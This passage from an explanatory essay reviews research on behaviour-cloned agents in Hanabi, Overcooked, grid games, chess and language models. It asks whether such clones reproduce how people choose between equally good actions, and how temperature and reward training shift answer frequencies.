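| Older card, with no hint about it | 43.2 | 18.3 | −17.6 |

The clone kept the most common convention but lost the rare ones. The human figures in the table come from the first collection of games. In the collection used to train the clone, the gap for colour hints about another card was 48.9, so the loss is somewhat smaller than the table shows, but still very large. The clone made few plays of its newest card without a hint about it, and 95.5% of them failed.

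The control did better overall. Across the different kinds of play, its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of level 5. In a separate series of clones of level 5, the correlation rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000.

Fukushima and Puphal conclude that whether a clone loses a habit depends on how often that habit appears in the data. Only about 1% of plays in the training games, a few hundred examples, came just after a colour hint about another card. The control supports this explanation because it seems to have lost a rare habit too, despite its high correlation. Its gap on newest cards without a hint was 2.6 points, compared with 23.5 for its source. The human conventions may therefore have disappeared because they were rare, rather than because cloning can't capture something about people.

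The choice of partner raises another doubt. A finesse works only if the partner intends one, and level 5 almost never does. A clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would sometimes respond to a hint by playing a card that level 5 had not meant to recommend, and lose a life. Fukushima and Puphal argue that the partner can't be the whole explanation, because the control did better with the same partner. But the control had learned from that partner's games, so it shared level 5's conventions. Experienced people would probably also have a smaller gap if they played with level 5, and testing some would show how much smaller.

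The result also applies only to plain cloning from a small dataset. In AH2AC2, the benchmark that released the training games, the clones that stand in for people learned from 147,621 games and then trained further by playing, so they may have kept more of how people choose.

A team can lose a convention with little change in its score. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 from making its most important kind of conventional play, its average score of about 24 fell by 0.39 points, while blocking other plays at random just as often lowered it by 0.27. Level 5 made many of the blocked plays a turn or two later. Blocking the eight most important kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the separate losses.

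All of this is indirect evidence about ties. Players could once have settled on a different meaning for the same hint, but partners now rely on the finesse, so it is a convention in Lewis's sense and players who ignore it lose lives. The experiment therefore tests whether clones preserve the outcome of an old arbitrary choice, not how they pick between options that are equally good today.

### Cloned cooks and the value of history

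An older experiment includes something closer to a tie between equally good actions during play. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained clones of people who had played the cooking game Overcooked in pairs, using about 16 recorded games for each kitchen. The clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action.

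When two cooks block each other, either can step aside. With people, one of them usually does so after a moment. A clone that responds only to the current positions has no record of having just tried to walk on, so it is likely to try again. If each clone walks on with 99% probability, it takes about 50 steps on average before one of them does something else, an eighth of a 400-step game. The random rule gets the cooks moving, but it doesn't model how people give way.

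Clones can evidently still be useful training partners without closely matching people. Carroll and colleagues found that, in most kitchens, artificial agents that had trained with a clone did better with real people than agents that had trained only with other artificial agents. This was true even though the clone was much worse at predicting those people than at predicting the clone that stood in for people in simulation.

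Giving a clone some history is a more natural remedy than random actions, and Laidlaw and Dragan's policy distribution does this by using a player's past actions. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tested how useful history is for prediction in a simpler game. In their study, 190 people each played 30 rounds on an 8-by-8 grid, moving to a given goal while an artificial partner moved to another. Their clone predicted 79% of the actions of people it had not seen before, compared with 45% for a model that assumed everyone took the shortest path.

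Yu and colleagues take that difference as a sign that people are far from optimal. Some of it may come from ties between equally good actions. Someone who has to go three squares across and three squares up on an open grid has 20 equally short routes, and a model that predicts one of them will often be wrong about a person whose route is just as short.

Adding both players' earlier actions to the clone's input made its predictions more accurate. Habit could be part of the reason, but earlier actions also give clues about where each player is going. In a later experiment, people chose their own goals and scored only if they and their partner reached the same kind of goal. The clone predicted 61% of their actions when given a random goal, and 73% when given a goal from a model of what people would infer from the partner's moves. More accurate predictions from adding earlier actions are therefore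 not enough to show that a clone has learned how someone chooses between equally good actions.

### Predicting chess moves

Chess provides much more data. The position on the board, together with a few details such as the right to castle, contains everything a player needs to choose the best move, so if earlier positions also help to predict the next move, they must contain information about the players.

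Including previous moves helps a model predict a person's next move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict the chess moves of people at different skill levels. The best of them matched just over 52% of moves, and including the previous six moves by each side improved the results significantly. The latest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the seven previous positions raised the accuracy of a small version from 54.0% to 55.4%, while going back 31 positions brought no further improvement. The benefit was largest for weaker players.

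Nobody knows how close 57.1% is to the highest accuracy a model could reach. *Maia-2* (2024) notes that this maximum is far below 100%, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for players of low and medium skill has levelled off at about 50% because their play is inconsistent. A missed prediction might be due to a tie between equally good moves, but the player might just as well have blundered or followed a plan that the model didn't detect.

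*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) showed that training Maia further on one person's games improves its predictions for that person. According to *Matilda* (2026), the improvement was 4 to 5 percentage points for players with at least 5,000 games. Tang and colleagues' 20-game method gained 1.8 points, less than half as much.

Their perplexity figures give a better idea of how much it learned. With 20 games, perplexity fell from 4.53 to 4.30, as if the model were choosing among slightly fewer equally likely moves. Per move, that is a tiny difference. Over a game with 40 predicted moves, however, it makes the player's actual moves about eight times as probable:

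$$\left(\frac{4.53}{4.30}\right)^{40} \approx 8$$

Together, small habits can identify a player. Given about 20 games, part of the same system picked the right player from 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy.

These results mix ties with everything else that makes players different, including their mistakes. Hanna's models of elite players contain a step that separates the two. The model proposes its five likeliest moves, with probabilities $p_i$. The chess program Stockfish then estimates how much worse each move is than the best of the five, a loss $c_i$ in hundredths of a pawn, and the final probabilities are

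$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{-2c_i/100}$$

A move that loses a pawn keeps 14% of its weight relative to the best move. If two moves are equally good, the ratio between their weights doesn't change, so a player's 70:30 preference for one of them stays 70:30. This reweighting removes many blunders without changing how the player breaks ties, at least where Stockfish's quick estimate is correct. Researchers could use the same estimates to find positions with several equally good moves and measure a clone's log loss only on those.

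Making a model more like a player in one respect may not make it more like them in another. Hanna tried two ways of adapting a model to a player. One mainly brought the wins, draws and losses between pairs of models closer to the real results. The other made the models' openings much more realistic but had little effect on the results. Combining them improved both, although Hanna tried this only after seeing how the first two had done.

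Sogliuzzo and colleagues found that adding a search through possible future moves to their models of 16 leading players reduced the share of correctly predicted moves from 45.5% to 26.3%. But it also brought the models' overall mix of moves closer to the players' own, reducing the average distance from 0.141 to 0.101. For comparison, two samples of the same player's games were 0.046 apart on average.

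They warn that the search may have smoothed out the mix of moves without capturing anyone's style. The improvement could also be partly because the version without search always played the move it rated most likely, which removes variety wherever a player alternates between good moves. Drawing moves at random according to the model's probabilities, without search, would have tested this.

### Language models

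Language models first learn to predict text and imitate written answers by minimising log loss. Developers then train most of them further on rewards, which may come from people's ratings or automatic checks. If people give many equally good answers to a question and a model almost always gives the same one, either stage of training could be responsible.

With enough data, imitation alone would reproduce how often people give each answer. With one written answer per question, it can lead to over-replication, as it does in robots. Settings at the time of use also affect how often each answer appears. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the *temperature*, then rescales the results and draws an answer. At $T = 0.5$, a 70:30 split becomes 84:16, even though the model has not changed.

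Training on rewards often includes a penalty for moving away from the imitating model $\pi_0$. Developers maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_0$, and the best possible policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

If all the acceptable answers earn the same reward, this policy makes bad answers rarer and leaves the ratios between the good ones unchanged. Without the penalty, every mixture of the best answers earns the same reward, so the objective does not favour the original ratios.

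Reward models often score equally good answers differently, and even small differences can have a large effect. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, 35% of people who were free to name any flower said rose and 14% said daffodil, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Suppose a model has learned that ratio by imitation. If its reward for "rose" is higher than for "daffodil" by $\beta$, the ratio becomes 6.8 to 1, and if it is higher by $3\beta$, the ratio becomes 50 to 1. The model would then say "rose" far more often than people do, even though its developers never meant to prefer one flower to another.

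Tang and colleagues adapted their chess method to language models to imitate the style of individual authors. They first trained a model on 100 authors with a lot of published text. With 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a new author, this preparation lowered perplexity from 16.84 to 16.55, a small gain in predicting the next token. This doesn't show whether the model varies its choices as the author would.

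Hanna also describes a project by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built models of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. On survey questions the models had not seen, they matched people's answers 86% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. This measure allows for people not being perfectly predictable, but it can be too generous when someone finds two answers equally good. Someone who picks between two answers by tossing a coin agrees with their earlier answer half the time. Any prediction is also right half the time, so even a model that has no information about the person scores 100%. For someone who gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, a model that always gives the more common answer scores 121%.

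To separate the effects of imitation and reward training, researchers could ask many people a question with several equally good answers, then sample many answers to it from a model before and after reward training, at a temperature of 1. The difference between the people's answers and the earlier model's would measure how well imitation had worked, and the difference between the two versions of the model would measure the effect of reward training. Each person would have to answer more than once, because people with fixed favourites and people who pick afresh each time can produce the same overall spread of answers.
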